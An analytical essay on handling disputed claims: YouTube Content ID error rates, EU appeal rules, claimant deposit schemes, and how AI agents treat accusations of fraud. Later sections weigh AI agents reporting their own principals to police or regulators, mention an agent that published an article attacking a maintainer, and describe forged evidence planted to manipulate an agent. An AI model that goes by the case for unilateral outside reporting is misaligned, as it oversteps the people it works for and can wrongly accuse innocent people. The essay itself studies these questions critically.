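A dispute rate of 0.51% might mean that Content ID is almost always right, or that most people who receive a wrong claim don't dispute it. YouTube's figures are consistent with both explanations. In 2025, uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. If all of those claims were wrong and everyone who received a wrong claim disputed it successfully, the error rate was 0.35%. If only one in ten did, it was 3.5%, and if only one in a hundred did, it was about 35%.

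Uploaders can have good reasons not to dispute a claim. In late 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that video creators were afraid to do so because a dispute could lead to a formal removal request and then a copyright strike, and with enough strikes they could lose their channel. One music reviewer accepted every claim because fighting could take months, and lost most or all of the direct income from the videos. But many uploaders who accept a claim have presumably used a song without permission and know it, and someone with a private holiday video may not care who gets the advertising revenue.

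Testing the system from outside avoids having to guess who would complain. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode for *Out of Tune?* and recorded which ones drew claims. They found that 45% of the videos that should not have drawn a claim did, and they blame this mainly on copyright trolls, people who claim rights they do not have. YouTube's system also missed 45% of the videos it should have claimed.

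The share of YouTube's claims that are wrong could still be far below 45%. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 uploads with music use protected songs without permission, and ten use music that nobody may claim. At the error rates in the test, the system would make about 545 correct claims and four or five false ones, so fewer than 1% of its claims would be wrong. Yet someone who had carefully chosen free music would have an almost even chance of receiving a false claim. These proportions are invented, but they show how a system can look accurate on average and still treat a small group of honest people badly.

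Keller has drawn both conclusions at different times. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Keller (2021) calculated from YouTube's first published figures that uploaders had won 60% of 3.7 million disputes in six months. He concluded that Content ID had taken at least 2.2 million unjustified actions, and probably many more, because research on takedowns suggested that few wronged users complain.

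By 2024 he considered overblocking real but marginal. He pointed out that most claims concerned advertising revenue and did not block anything. YouTube had also introduced a faster appeal for blocked videos, probably in response to laws like Germany's, and uploaders used it 94,343 times in the second half of 2023. Since about 45% of these appeals failed, he estimated some 50,000 unjustified automatic blocks, or 0.005% of the roughly one billion claims made in those six months. He added that uploaders disputed automated claims about half as often as manual ones. Manual claims probably involve harder cases, however, which weakens the comparison. YouTube notes that rightholders make them on videos the software missed, including those with only fleeting uses.

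Keller is right that Article 17 did not produce the mass blocking its opponents feared, and that the 2.2 million wrong claims did not all block videos. But his 0.005% is too low as an error rate for blocking, because he divided by all claims, and fewer than a tenth of those could have been blocks. The rate among blocks was therefore at least ten times higher, or about 0.05%. His estimate also leaves out anyone who used the ordinary dispute process or never objected, a gap he had warned about in 2021. YouTube's figures cannot fill that gap, and they cover only one company.

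### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, has a separate Article 17, which requires hosts to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something. The act covers all illegal content, including counterfeit goods, and applies to marketplaces, so it would be the relevant law if the lamp were on sale through a marketplace in the EU.

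A marketplace that removed the listing would have to tell the seller which facts it relied on, whether it acted on a complaint, whether it used automated tools, which law or rule the listing broke, and how to challenge the decision. The seller would then have at least six months to appeal to the marketplace free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise these appeals, and the marketplace may not decide them by software alone. The rival could use the same process if the marketplace rejected the complaint.

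Either side could also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. Its decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform must pay the body's fees if it loses. A user who loses does not usually have to cover the platform's costs. This gives a seller with $1,500 at stake an alternative to court. The smallest companies are exempt from the rules on appeals and dispute bodies, but they must still give reasons.

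The act requires platforms to warn people who often send clearly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. YouTube's experience suggests why this is needed. In 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6% of removal requests through its public web form to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools, which fewer people can use. YouTube lists competitors among the common abusers, along with "backdaters", who make their own copy look older than the original. Backdaters would fool an agent that accepts the earliest date as proof of ownership.

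The act also requires large platforms to regularly publish figures on their decisions. Google does so twice a year for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube.

### What a human reviewer adds

Lawmakers required human review in 2019 partly because filters could not recognize a joke or a quotation. That reason is weaker now, because current AI models can recognize when a video mocks the song it uses and explain why that might count as parody. In many disputes, they may judge the context as well as a tired employee who has a few minutes per case.

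A person can still catch errors that a second copy of the model would repeat. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts 10% of false complaints, and so does a human reviewer. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false complaints get past both. If the reviewer approves whatever the agent recommends, 10% still do, and the review only adds delay. It therefore helps to show the reviewer both sides' evidence before the agent's conclusion. A human reviewer also gives the respondent someone who can answer for the decision, which matters to anyone who thinks people are owed a hearing for its own sake.

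Human review is manageable only if people review disputes and leave the other claims to software. At ten minutes each, the 12.8 million disputes of 2025 would occupy about 1,070 full-time reviewers, while all 2.5 billion claims would require about 209,000. But a review that starts only when someone objects doesn't help people who are too frightened or busy to object. Germany's presumption protects some of them, because a short clip stays online without any action by the user.

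### Defaults for an agent

A developer could give an agent similar defaults, starting with the cases where it should leave things as they are. A shop might have its agent keep a product on sale if there is a manufacturer's invoice for it on file, or keep a critical customer review up if the only complaint comes from the company it criticizes. The agent could acknowledge such a complaint and invite further evidence without taking anything down.

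At the other extreme, some complaints need no judgment. For example, a listing may use exact copies of the claimant's product photographs, and the shop's own records may show that it took them from the claimant's website. The agent can take those photographs down at once. It should send every other complaint to a named person, with both sides' evidence and a deadline.

The lamp belongs in this last group. If the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the lamp is counterfeit, the expected cost of a one-week review is $150 if it hides the listing, $117 if it leaves the lamp on sale, and $30 if it holds shipments. Holding shipments is the best option, but the German default of leaving things up is still better than hiding the listing. If the complaint came from the manufacturer, and 95% of its earlier complaints had proved correct, the expected cost would be $158 for leaving the lamp up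 and $25 for hiding it. The agent should then treat the manufacturer as a trusted rightholder and hide the listing before the review. It should do the same if the lamp might start a fire, for the same reason that German law does not make the owner of a live broadcast wait a week.

People can exploit fixed rules. Once sellers learn that an invoice keeps a listing up, some will forge invoices, just as some uploaders will trim their clips to 14 seconds. The agent can limit this by recording how the reviewer decides each case and withdrawing the presumption from sellers who abuse it. The developer should also have someone check a random sample of undisputed cases to estimate how many wrong decisions go unchallenged, which YouTube's dispute figures cannot show.

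## Making the claimant pay a deposit

US takedown law rarely penalizes a company for filing a false complaint about a rival's lamp. Under a deposit scheme, the claimant pays a deposit up front and loses it if the claim proves false, whether it lied or made an honest mistake.

### Church's proposal

Church designed a deposit scheme for trademark claims on online marketplaces. A trademark owner reports a product as counterfeit and pays a deposit, and the marketplace takes the listing down while it decides whether the claim is right. If it finds that the product is counterfeit, it refunds the deposit. Otherwise, it restores the listing and gives the whole deposit to the accused seller. A trademark owner who disagrees can still sue, but the deposit does not increase to cover the time a lawsuit takes.

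Church keeps removal as the first step because a warning would give counterfeiters time to list the same goods under new accounts. The claimant pays a deposit because trademark complaints are more tempting to abuse than copyright complaints. A shopper who can't buy one lamp will probably buy another, so a claimant can gain sales by having a rival's lamp removed. Removing a video won't necessarily bring the claimant more viewers.

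The deposit is either three weeks of the accused seller's average sales or half the claimant's own revenue from the product over three weeks, whichever is lower. The marketplace already has most of these figures and estimates the rest.

Suppose the rival owns the trademark and earns $1,000 a week from its own lamp. Three weeks of the shop's sales come to $6,000, and half the rival's revenue over three weeks is $1,500, so the rival deposits the smaller amount, $1,500. That would cover the shop's lost profit but only a quarter of its lost sales.

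Church expects the sales figure to give a wrongly accused seller roughly what it would have made anyway, but this treats sales as profit. A shop that received $6,000 without buying or shipping any lamps would be $4,500 better off than if nobody had complained. A seller might even make a genuine lamp look suspicious to attract a complaint.

### When a false claim stops paying

The listing comes down before anyone has judged the claim, so a dishonest rival keeps the extra sales whatever the marketplace later decides. Let G be the rival's gain from the removal, D the deposit, and q the chance that the marketplace exposes the claim as false. The rival expects to lose qD, so lying stops paying when

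qD > G

or, dividing by D, when q > G/D.

If half of the shop's lost sales move to the rival, the rival sells $3,000 more over the three weeks. At a 25% margin, it gains $750. The required probability of exposure then depends on the rival's size.

| Rival's weekly revenue from its own lamp | Deposit | Chance of exposure needed to deter a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $600 | None is high enough |
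| $1,000 | $1,500 | Over 50% |
| $2,000 | $3,000 | Over 25% |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | Over 12.5% |
| $100,000 | $6,000 | Over 12.5% |

The scheme is therefore weakest against small claimants. A rival earning less than $500 a week from its lamp would profit from lying even if the marketplace caught it every time. A fraudster who has registered a trademark but sold nothing would owe no deposit unless the marketplace used its power to estimate missing sales figures. A minimum deposit would fix this, but it would burden honest claimants with little money.

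The table also leaves out gains that last longer than three weeks. If customers get used to buying the rival's lamp, or remember the shop as the one accused of selling fakes, restoring the listing won't undo the damage.

### What honest claimants risk

An honest claimant can also lose the deposit if the marketplace wrongly rejects its claim, so by the same arithmetic, it gains on average from filing only if the chance of a wrongful rejection is below G/D. For the $1,500 deposit, G/D is 50%, so the scheme separates honest rivals from dishonest ones if the marketplace catches more than half of false claims and rejects fewer than half of true ones. For the $6,000 deposit, the marketplace must reject fewer than 12.5% of true claims.

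Suppose 20% of true claims are rejected. A large rival with a true claim then expects to lose $1,200 of its deposit and gain $750 in sales, so it may not complain. It would complain only if permanently removing the fake were worth over about $560 more than the three weeks' gain.

A deposit is more likely to deter claimants who gain little from a removal. A manufacturer whose genuine lamp costs ten times as much as the fake might earn only $100 from a removal, because few buyers would switch. A 7% chance of losing $1,500 would be enough to put it off. The claimants who expect to gain most are the least deterred, and they also have the strongest motive to lie.

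On the other hand, a deposit gives honest claimants a reason to check before they complain. If the rival can buy and inspect the shop's lamp for $60, doing so is worthwhile when it has more than a 4% chance of preventing a $1,500 loss. The rival can probably inspect the lamp better than the shop's agent can, because it knows its own product.

Whether a deposit is worthwhile depends on how many true and false claims it deters. Of the 200 monthly complaints that followed the lenient removal policy, 70 were true. If a deposit deterred nine in ten of the false complaints and one in ten of the true ones, 13 false and 63 true complaints would remain. The chance that a complaint is true would rise from 35% to 83%, which is above the lamp's evidence threshold of 75%. But seven honest claimants a month would stay silent, and the marketplace would never learn about them.

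### Security for injunctions

US federal courts have long asked claimants for money in a similar situation. A preliminary injunction can order a company to stop selling a product before trial. The judge has to forecast the outcome from limited evidence, so Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the party seeking the order to provide security, usually a bond. *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* (Crouch, 2026) describes this as pricing the risk that the early order is wrong. The judge chooses an amount "proper to pay the costs and damages" of a party who was wrongfully restrained. In the lamp example, a judge would therefore start from the shop's likely loss, regardless of the rival's revenue.

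These sums can be large. Global NAPs, a telephone company, obtained an order that stopped Verizon from cutting off its service over unpaid fees while Global NAPs appealed. When the appeal failed, the trial court released $16 million in security to Verizon, and the First Circuit upheld the payment.

In the Second Circuit's *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc.* (2014), the claimant obtained a temporary order and then dropped its lawsuit. The appeals court held that the trial court could still award damages from the security the claimant had posted, if it first found the restraint wrongful. A deposit scheme needs the same rule, because otherwise the rival could keep the lamp off the market for 20 days, withdraw the complaint and ask for its deposit back.

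Security can also be too small to cover the loss. In *Atomic Oil Co. of Oklahoma, Inc. v. Bardahl Oil Company*, Bardahl alleged damages well above the two bonds its opponent had posted, and the trial court awarded it $75,000, the full amount of the bonds.

A judge normally hears from both parties before granting a preliminary injunction, while Church's marketplace removes the listing before hearing from the seller. But Church's seller would be paid as soon as the marketplace had decided. A wrongly restrained company may wait years for its money, because nobody is liable on the security without a final judgment, as the US Justice Department explains in its manual for government lawyers.

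### Rich and poor claimants

Any deposit is easier for a rich claimant to pay. Church addresses this with the lower-of-two formula, which ties the deposit to what a small claimant earns. This helps, but the rival in the example must still deposit $1,500 to make one complaint, which is twice the $750 profit it makes from its lamp in three weeks at a 25% margin.

The formula also limits each deposit but not the total. If 20 sellers each list $100 worth of fake lamps a week, the deposit for each complaint is $300, and the rival needs $6,000 to complain about all of them. A counterfeiter could exploit this by splitting its stock among many accounts. Capping the total a claimant has to deposit at any one time would protect small manufacturers better.

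Federal courts deal with hardship by making exceptions. Prison Legal News' *Preliminary Injunctions/TROs Require Posting of Bond* lists grounds on which courts have waived the bond, including a high probability that the claimant will win and an opponent that is a local government and would lose little by obeying the order. Claimants who want a smaller bond should be ready to show why they need one. In a 2005 case summarized in Quimbee's *Save Our Sonoran, Inc. v. Flowers*, an environmental group that wanted to stop construction in the desert asked for a nominal bond but gave no evidence that a larger one would cause hardship, and the court set the bond at $50,000.

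Waivers also have critics. Senator Chuck Grassley complained in a letter to the US attorney general that courts routinely issue orders against the government without the security the rule requires, which can leave taxpayers with billions of dollars in costs.

An agent that waived the deposit for hardship would also have to check the claim of hardship, and it can't see a stranger's bank account. It would do better to waive the deposit for strong evidence that anyone who can afford a lamp could provide, such as photographs of a purchased lamp beside a genuine one with the differences marked.

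Rich abusers raise the opposite problem, because a large company might consider $6,000 a cheap way to remove a competitor for three weeks. Church replies that the competitor receives the money, so bullying defeats its own purpose. This is right in the lamp example, where each failed attempt would leave the shop $4,500 richer.

The reply is weaker if the rival can choose when to complain. Suppose the lamp sells for $2,000 a week on average but $10,000 a week before Christmas. A large rival that complains in early December still deposits $6,000, while the shop loses $7,500 in profit and the rival gains $3,750. The chance of exposure needed to deter it rises from 12.5% to 62.5%. Church expects weekly averages to smooth out such fluctuations, but here averaging makes the timing profitable. Church also accepts that marketplaces could make the calculation more detailed, though this would make it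 more expensive and less transparent. Basing the deposit on sales in the same weeks of the previous year would be a fairly simple improvement.

### An interested judge and harms without a price

Church would let the marketplace decide because it has the sales data. But Church also points out that a marketplace earns the same commission on a fake as on a genuine product, so it has a reason to tolerate some counterfeiting. Rejecting a true complaint would let it earn that commission again. Claimants could go to court afterwards, and Church suggests that Congress might create a cheaper tribunal for these disputes, like the one for small copyright claims.

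A shop that sells its own stock is an even worse judge, because its agent would be deciding whether the shop gets the rival's $1,500. In that case, someone independent has to hold the money and make the decision, and the shop's agent should only pass on the evidence.

Sales figures also measure only some of the harm. If a restaurant falsely claims that a critical review infringes its copyright, the reviewer loses no sales when the review comes down, so Church's first figure would be zero. Readers lose useful information, but nobody can say what deposit would make up for that. Some claimants shouldn't pay anything. A customer whose lamp gave off sparks gains nothing from reporting it, so even a $20 deposit might keep a safety warning from reaching the shop. Charging victims to report leaked intimate images would be cruel and counterproductive.

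### Claims that stand unless someone objects

A blockchain is a shared public record that no single party controls, and a smart contract is a program on it that holds and pays out money under fixed rules. UMA uses smart contracts to settle questions of fact, such as who won an election. Someone proposes an answer and posts a deposit, called a bond. Anyone may dispute the answer during a set period by posting their own bond. If nobody does, UMA accepts the answer, returns the bond and pays the proposer a reward.

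When someone disputes an answer, people who have deposited UMA's digital tokens vote on it. They vote secretly during one 24-hour period and reveal their votes during the next, and an answer needs 65% of the deposited tokens to win. Voters who side with the majority receive money taken from those who voted the other way or didn't vote. The loser of the dispute forfeits the bond, and a successful disputer gets part of it.

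UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. Like YouTube's low dispute rate, this figure doesn't show how many wrong answers went unchallenged. In a September 2026 design for compensating people whom AI agents harm, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, work out when objecting is worthwhile. If both sides post the same bond B, the winner takes the loser's, and an inspection costs c, an objector should act only if the probability that the claim is false exceeds

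1/2 + c/(2B)

With $1,500 bonds and a $60 inspection, a challenger breaks even if there is a 52% chance that the claim is false. With $100 bonds, the break-even chance is 80%, and with bonds under $60, a challenge loses money even if the claim is obviously false. Small false claims therefore tend to survive. In simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, uncompensated losses rose about fivefold when nobody challenged inflated claims.

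If the shop used this system, the rival would post $1,500, and the lamp's listing would come down unless the seller matched the deposit in time. Unlike in Church's scheme, the seller would get a warning before the removal. But a seller who couldn't raise $1,500 would lose the listing by default, so the system would disadvantage poor respondents instead of poor claimants.

A wrong answer can survive a challenge. In 2025, Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, used UMA to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal proposed by President Trump. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that the $7 million market settled on "yes" although the two countries had reached no agreement. Someone challenged the result, but a large token holder voted heavily for "yes" and the answer stood. Polymarket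 acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question. It also explains that voters earn money by agreeing with the majority, so a smaller voter who expects a large holder to win has a reason to vote the same way, even for a false answer. UMA's defense is that a corrupt vote would destroy the value of the attackers' tokens, which they can't withdraw for a week. This may protect better against blatant fraud than against a false answer on one disputed bet.

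Unclear wording causes disputes even without manipulation. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, June 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation. UMA was meant to work without trusted parties, but it now has a managed version that relies on some. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin, administrators of this version can restrict who proposes answers and adjust the size of bonds.

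These disputes suggest that every deposit scheme is limited by its judge. The claimant is betting on the judge's decision, and that amounts to betting on the truth only if the judge is accurate and independent. If the judge is a language model, a dishonest claimant with money at stake will look for wording that persuades it.

### Deposits for AI agents

Proposals for AI agents to post deposits have multiplied since 2025, but most would make the agent pay for its own misconduct. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (2025) suggests tiers of collateral that agents forfeit if they misbehave, with human panels reviewing contested penalties. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), the deposit could be computing time instead of cash. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) comes closer to a deposit on claims, because a client who says the work is bad must post a bond matching the money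 the agent staked before starting the task. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents does.

One argument for such stakes is that agents can easily change identity. An agent's operator may be able to escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name, which a person usually can't do. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that can cheat once for a quick gain, and finds that a stake tied to its activity increases what it stands to lose. The same reasoning applies to claimants. A deposit works even when a claimant's account is too new to have a record that a shop's agent could check.

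*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most fully tested design with a claimant's bond. A company that runs an agent makes a promise about its behavior, such as that it will never delete anything without permission, and sets money aside to back the promise. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond. The company then has three days to give its records to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if it has altered the records, the user wins. If the verifier finds a violation, the user gets the payout and the bond back. Otherwise, the company keeps the bond.

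This deadline is worth copying because it requires whoever has the evidence to produce it. A marketplace could likewise give the lamp's seller three days to send invoices, as long as it accepted other proof from sellers who had honestly lost theirs.

But the verifier often misses violations. Across three sets of test tasks, it detected 63.6% of the runs in which an agent had broken a rule, and it raised false alarms in 6.7% of runs without a violation. It did much worse on customer service tasks, where it caught 16.3% of one model's violations, mainly because customers had given or refused permission in ordinary conversation that the software could not check.

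Hua and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how large the bond should be, though they did not make one themselves. Suppose the payout is $100 and each claim succeeds at the rate measured for runs. A dishonest customer has a 6.7% chance of winning, so any bond above about $7 makes lying unprofitable. An honest customer has a 16.3% chance and should refuse any bond above about $19, so the company would have to set the bond within that narrow range.

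When the researchers had the agent record customers' permission in a fixed format, detection of the same model's violations rose to 62.6%. An honest customer could then reasonably accept a bond of up to about $167. Better records therefore helped honest claimants far more than any change to the bond could have.

Both designs also leave out harms that nobody can measure from records. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data and damaged reputations. Hua and colleagues' system could not have judged a case in which an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work, because no fixed rule can determine whether an article is defamatory.

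A developer can use these ideas without a blockchain. In simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, their blockchain-based system cut uncompensated losses by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs, but an ordinary company holding the money under the same payout rules did exactly as well. The blockchain is useful when the parties can't agree on who should hold the money.

### Complaints by the thousand

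Church proposed the deposit partly to prevent floods of notices, citing 6.5 million copyright notices a month in 2013. AI agents make such floods easier because they can write a thousand different, plausible complaints at almost no cost. A $1,500 deposit on each would tie up $1.5 million.

That would stop most people, but not necessarily someone who has money and expects to profit on average. Suppose each false complaint gains its sender $750, as before. If the marketplace exposes 60% of false complaints, someone who sends a thousand gains $750,000 but forfeits $900,000 in deposits, for a net loss of $150,000. If it exposes only 40%, the sender makes a net profit of $150,000. A rival sending one complaint might be afraid of losing the deposit, but someone sending a thousand can expect a total close to the average.

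If a flood of complaints forces reviewers to hurry, they may also catch a smaller share of the false ones. An agent can learn which wording works by sending a few dozen cheap complaints, then use that wording against expensive listings. A fixed deposit is therefore a poor defense against bulk complaints. A marketplace could raise the deposit for claimants whose recent complaints have failed, and stop removing listings automatically when complaints arrive faster than its reviewers can read them. Someone using many accounts could avoid the higher deposit, but not the pause on automatic removals.

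Agents will also file honest complaints in bulk, and the people and companies they act for need protection. When a brand's agent reports counterfeits, it pays the deposits with the brand's money. If a competitor tricks the agent into reporting genuine goods, the brand loses its deposit on each mistaken report, and the competitor may receive the money. The brand should limit how much its agent can have on deposit at once, and require a person's approval above that amount.

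A deposit can justify an agent acting sooner on a claim it receives. If the marketplace exposes 80% of false claims and the shop then receives $1,500 from the deposit, the shop's average loss from a wrongful removal falls from $1,500 to $300. If missing a counterfeit still costs $500, the evidence threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.375. This works only if money can repair the loss and someone other than the agent holds the deposit.

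## Handling accusations of wrongdoing

Accusations of fraud, theft or violence need more care than complaints about products, because a deposit can repay a shop for lost sales but can't restore an innocent employee's reputation.

An agent can hear an accusation from someone else or infer wrongdoing itself. If the warehouse manager tells a lamp shop's agent that the bookkeeper is paying invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist, the agent can ask the manager how she knows. But if the agent finds four payments to a company registered at the bookkeeper's home address while balancing the accounts, it has no claimant to question. It has inferred wrongdoing from files it received for another purpose, and it is both the accuser and the only judge of the evidence.

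The payments may have an innocent explanation that the accounts wouldn't show. For example, the bookkeeper's wife might run a packaging business from home, and the owner might have agreed to the arrangement over lunch.

### Four possible responses

The agent can tell its principal about the suspected wrongdoing, decline to continue, report to someone else inside the organization, or report to someone outside it. Discussions of whistleblowing sometimes treat these as the same thing, although an agent that asks the owner about a payment isn't going behind the owner's back.

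| Response | What the agent does | What an innocent bookkeeper may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the principal | Shows the owner the payments and asks about them | Some of the owner's trust |
| Decline to continue | Leaves the next invoice unpaid and explains why | Little, unless a real supplier needs the money |
| Report inside | Sends the records to the company's compliance officer | Weeks under investigation, perhaps a suspension |
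| Report outside | Writes to the police, a regulator or a newspaper | A job, a reputation, possibly their freedom |

Reporting a bookkeeper to the police requires much more evidence of fraud than asking the shop's owner about the invoices. The threshold for each step is W/(W + M), where W is the harm the step would do if the accusation were false and M is the harm it would prevent if the accusation were true. M should include only harm that a milder step would not prevent. Suppose a question to the owner would cause an innocent bookkeeper $50 worth of embarrassment, while fake invoices would cost the shop $5,000 if nobody asked. The agent should ask once the chance of fraud exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. A police report might cost an innocent bookkeeper $50,000 in wages and legal fees. If the owner would act on four out of five true warnings, a police report would prevent only the remaining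 fifth of the loss, or $1,000, so its threshold is 50,000/51,000, or about 98%.

An agent also needs little evidence to decline to continue, provided it gives its reason. The bookkeeper can then settle the matter by producing a contract, but wouldn't know what to address if the agent silently stopped paying. OpenAI allows this, since its models should refuse certain kinds of instruction and may politely push back on others, as a conscientious employee would.

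Deciding how to handle an accusation is harder when the accused is the person giving the agent its instructions. If a business owner sets up an agent for a bookkeeper who is then accused of fraud, the agent can ask the owner without reporting to an outsider, because the owner is also a principal. If the owner is the one committing fraud, the agent may have nobody to tell.

### Why searching for fraud produces false alarms

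Suppose agents review a million expense claims a year, and 100 of them are fraudulent. The agents detect 95% of the frauds and wrongly flag 0.5% of the honest claims. They will flag 95 frauds and about 5,000 honest claims, so fewer than 2% of the flagged claims will be fraudulent. If the agents reported every flagged claim to the police, they would accuse more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

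These rates are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the offense is rare. For half of the reports to be right, the agents could flag at most about one in 10,500 honest claims.

The same agents would do much better at checking specific accusations. Suppose 30% of managers' accusations are true. An agent is 190 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one (95% divided by 0.5%), so a flag raises the odds of fraud from 3:7 to about 81:1, a probability of almost 99%. The improvement comes entirely from the higher starting probability, which is 30% instead of 0.01%. This works only if the agent's evidence is independent of the accuser. If the manager supplied the invoices herself, the agent may flag the claim because she forged them.

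Human review can clear most of the honest claims that the larger search flags. Suppose a reviewer looks at all 5,095 flagged claims, confirms 90% of the frauds and wrongly confirms 2% of the honest claims. That leaves about 86 correct reports and 100 wrong ones, so 46% are correct. The reviewer then asks each accused person for an explanation and drops 95% of the remaining honest cases and 10% of the remaining frauds. About 77 correct reports and five wrong ones are left, so 94% are correct. At half an hour per claim, the first review would take about 2,550 hours, a little over one person's working year.

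The extra steps let 23 frauds escape instead of five. A careful forgery might also deceive both the agent and the reviewer, and then only the accused person's answer would reveal it.

### The argument for reporting to outsiders

Some wrongdoing seems too serious for an agent to keep to itself. Suppose an agent compiles data for a drug company and finds that the company is hiding patients' deaths from the regulator. The argument for contacting the regulator is that the harm is grave, the agent's principal is complicit, and nobody else can report it.

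Grave harm greatly lowers the threshold for reporting. If a false report costs the company $500,000 and failing to report a real cover-up costs patients $10 million, the agent should report when the chance of a cover-up exceeds about 5%. But a rule that lenient would attract false allegations of hidden deaths, as happened with the lamp complaints. The calculation also assumes that the only alternative is silence. If telling a compliance officer would probably stop the cover-up, an outside report prevents much less than $10 million of additional harm.

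The agent also has to infer whether its principal is complicit. A manager who dismisses a concern may be hiding something or may know something the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the fraud is real. If it is real, the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its principal is involved, and if the principal is involved, a 50% chance that nobody else would report it. The full argument requires all three to be true, so it applies with a probability of only 24%.

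*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI companies, makes a good case that agents will sometimes be the only witnesses to misconduct. As AI takes over research work, employees may no longer know enough about the details to notice it. In the essay's example, an agent working on a training system discovers that an outside account can read unreleased models. It traces this access to its own user, who has also switched off the alarms and added an unexplained route for sending data out of the company. If the agent asked the user for an explanation, it would warn someone who may be stealing the models.

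Even here, the agent in the example reports to a channel inside the company. The essay does not settle when an outside channel would be better, and it accepts that ordinary monitoring might catch the thief anyway. An agent that stays quiet can often keep a record for a later investigator, but a complicit principal may be able to delete it.

AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends legal protection for human whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they disclose, even if they can't prove it. A belief is reasonable if a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold it in the same circumstances. This standard suits people partly because they usually know the organization from the inside, and because many lose their careers over a report, which makes them cautious. An AI agent risks nothing by reporting, and it applies its standard to every file it opens. If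 it doesn't account for how rare fraud is, its suspicions can each seem reasonable to it and still be wrong most of the time.

### The argument against

An agent often sees only part of the evidence at first, as critics of outside reporting point out, but it can look further. *AIs as Whistleblowers* describes an agent that notices someone has removed three cases from a safety test with the note "remove flaky tests," which could be sabotage. The agent finds that two senior engineers approved the change, that a ticket documents the fault, and that improved tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report. Looking further works when the explanation is in writing, but it would not uncover a spoken agreement, such as one between a bookkeeper and a business owner over lunch.

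Somebody may also have planted the evidence. A person who wants a colleague fired could leave a forged invoice where the agent will find it, so that the agent makes the accusation for them. Access records may show who added the file and when, so the agent should check them before relying on evidence that was conveniently easy to find. Human investigators can fall for forgeries too, but a forger can reuse the same one against every copy of an agent.

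The accused also has no chance to answer before an agent reports them to outsiders. Supporters of outside reporting can reply that the accused will be heard later, when the police investigate and before anyone is punished. That order is sometimes right, but an employer may suspend someone as soon as the police call, much as Brian Doehr learned of the attachment on his house only after it was in place. Someone inside the company could decide when to tell the accused, and would often know more than the agent about what a warning might lead to.

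As the million expense claims show, a large number of errors is a strong reason not to report suspicions to the police automatically, but a much weaker reason not to send them to a reviewer. Reviewers have limited time, though, and one who finds that 98% of reports are wrong may stop reading them closely.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process that lets AI agents report misconduct outside the company but makes it hard to do so. An agent would first report to internal compliance any misconduct by the company that made or deployed it. It could go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the internal report failed or the case was urgent. For a report to count as protected whistleblowing, the agent must have had privileged access to the information, must allege real wrongdoing, and must use an approved channel. The allegation must also be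 coherent, and no reliable evidence may contradict it.

The ladder deals well with a complicit manager, because the agent can move up without proving complicity. But its test of the evidence is weak, because a planted invoice is coherent and may go uncontradicted until the accused has spoken. None of the conditions requires hearing from the accused, so that has to happen in the investigation that follows. The agent would also have to judge urgency itself, and a claimant who wants to skip the internal step will say that lives are at stake.

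Slavkovik and colleagues treat an agent's reports about its own user as a separate problem of confidentiality. They discuss a smart home that detects the smell of marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. They favor very strong privacy at home and want governments to decide what such devices may report.

### OpenAI's rule against enforcement

OpenAI is stricter, and the October 2025 version of its Model Spec forbids models from pursuing the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality," including through whistleblowing and vigilantism. The rule has the highest level of authority, so no developer or user can override it. OpenAI applies the same restraint to private quarrels. For example, a model can advise a user on how to approach a difficult colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

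The rule still appears to allow reporting when a principal has asked for it. A model may consider law and morality when doing so serves its instructions. If the shop's owner tells the agent to report suspicious payments to an outside accountant, the agent is following instructions when it does so. Without that instruction, it could raise the payments with the owner or refuse to make another one, but it could not call the police.

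This makes planted evidence less useful to a forger, who can't use the agent to reach the police. It also lets a company give an agent access to its files without wondering whom the agent might contact. However, an agent at the drug company couldn't alert the regulator even if the evidence were overwhelming. It could refuse to falsify the data, but the company might find another way to do that. OpenAI has in effect accepted that agents will fail to act on some true claims, in order to rule out a whole class of wrongful actions.

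### When OpenAI itself calls the police

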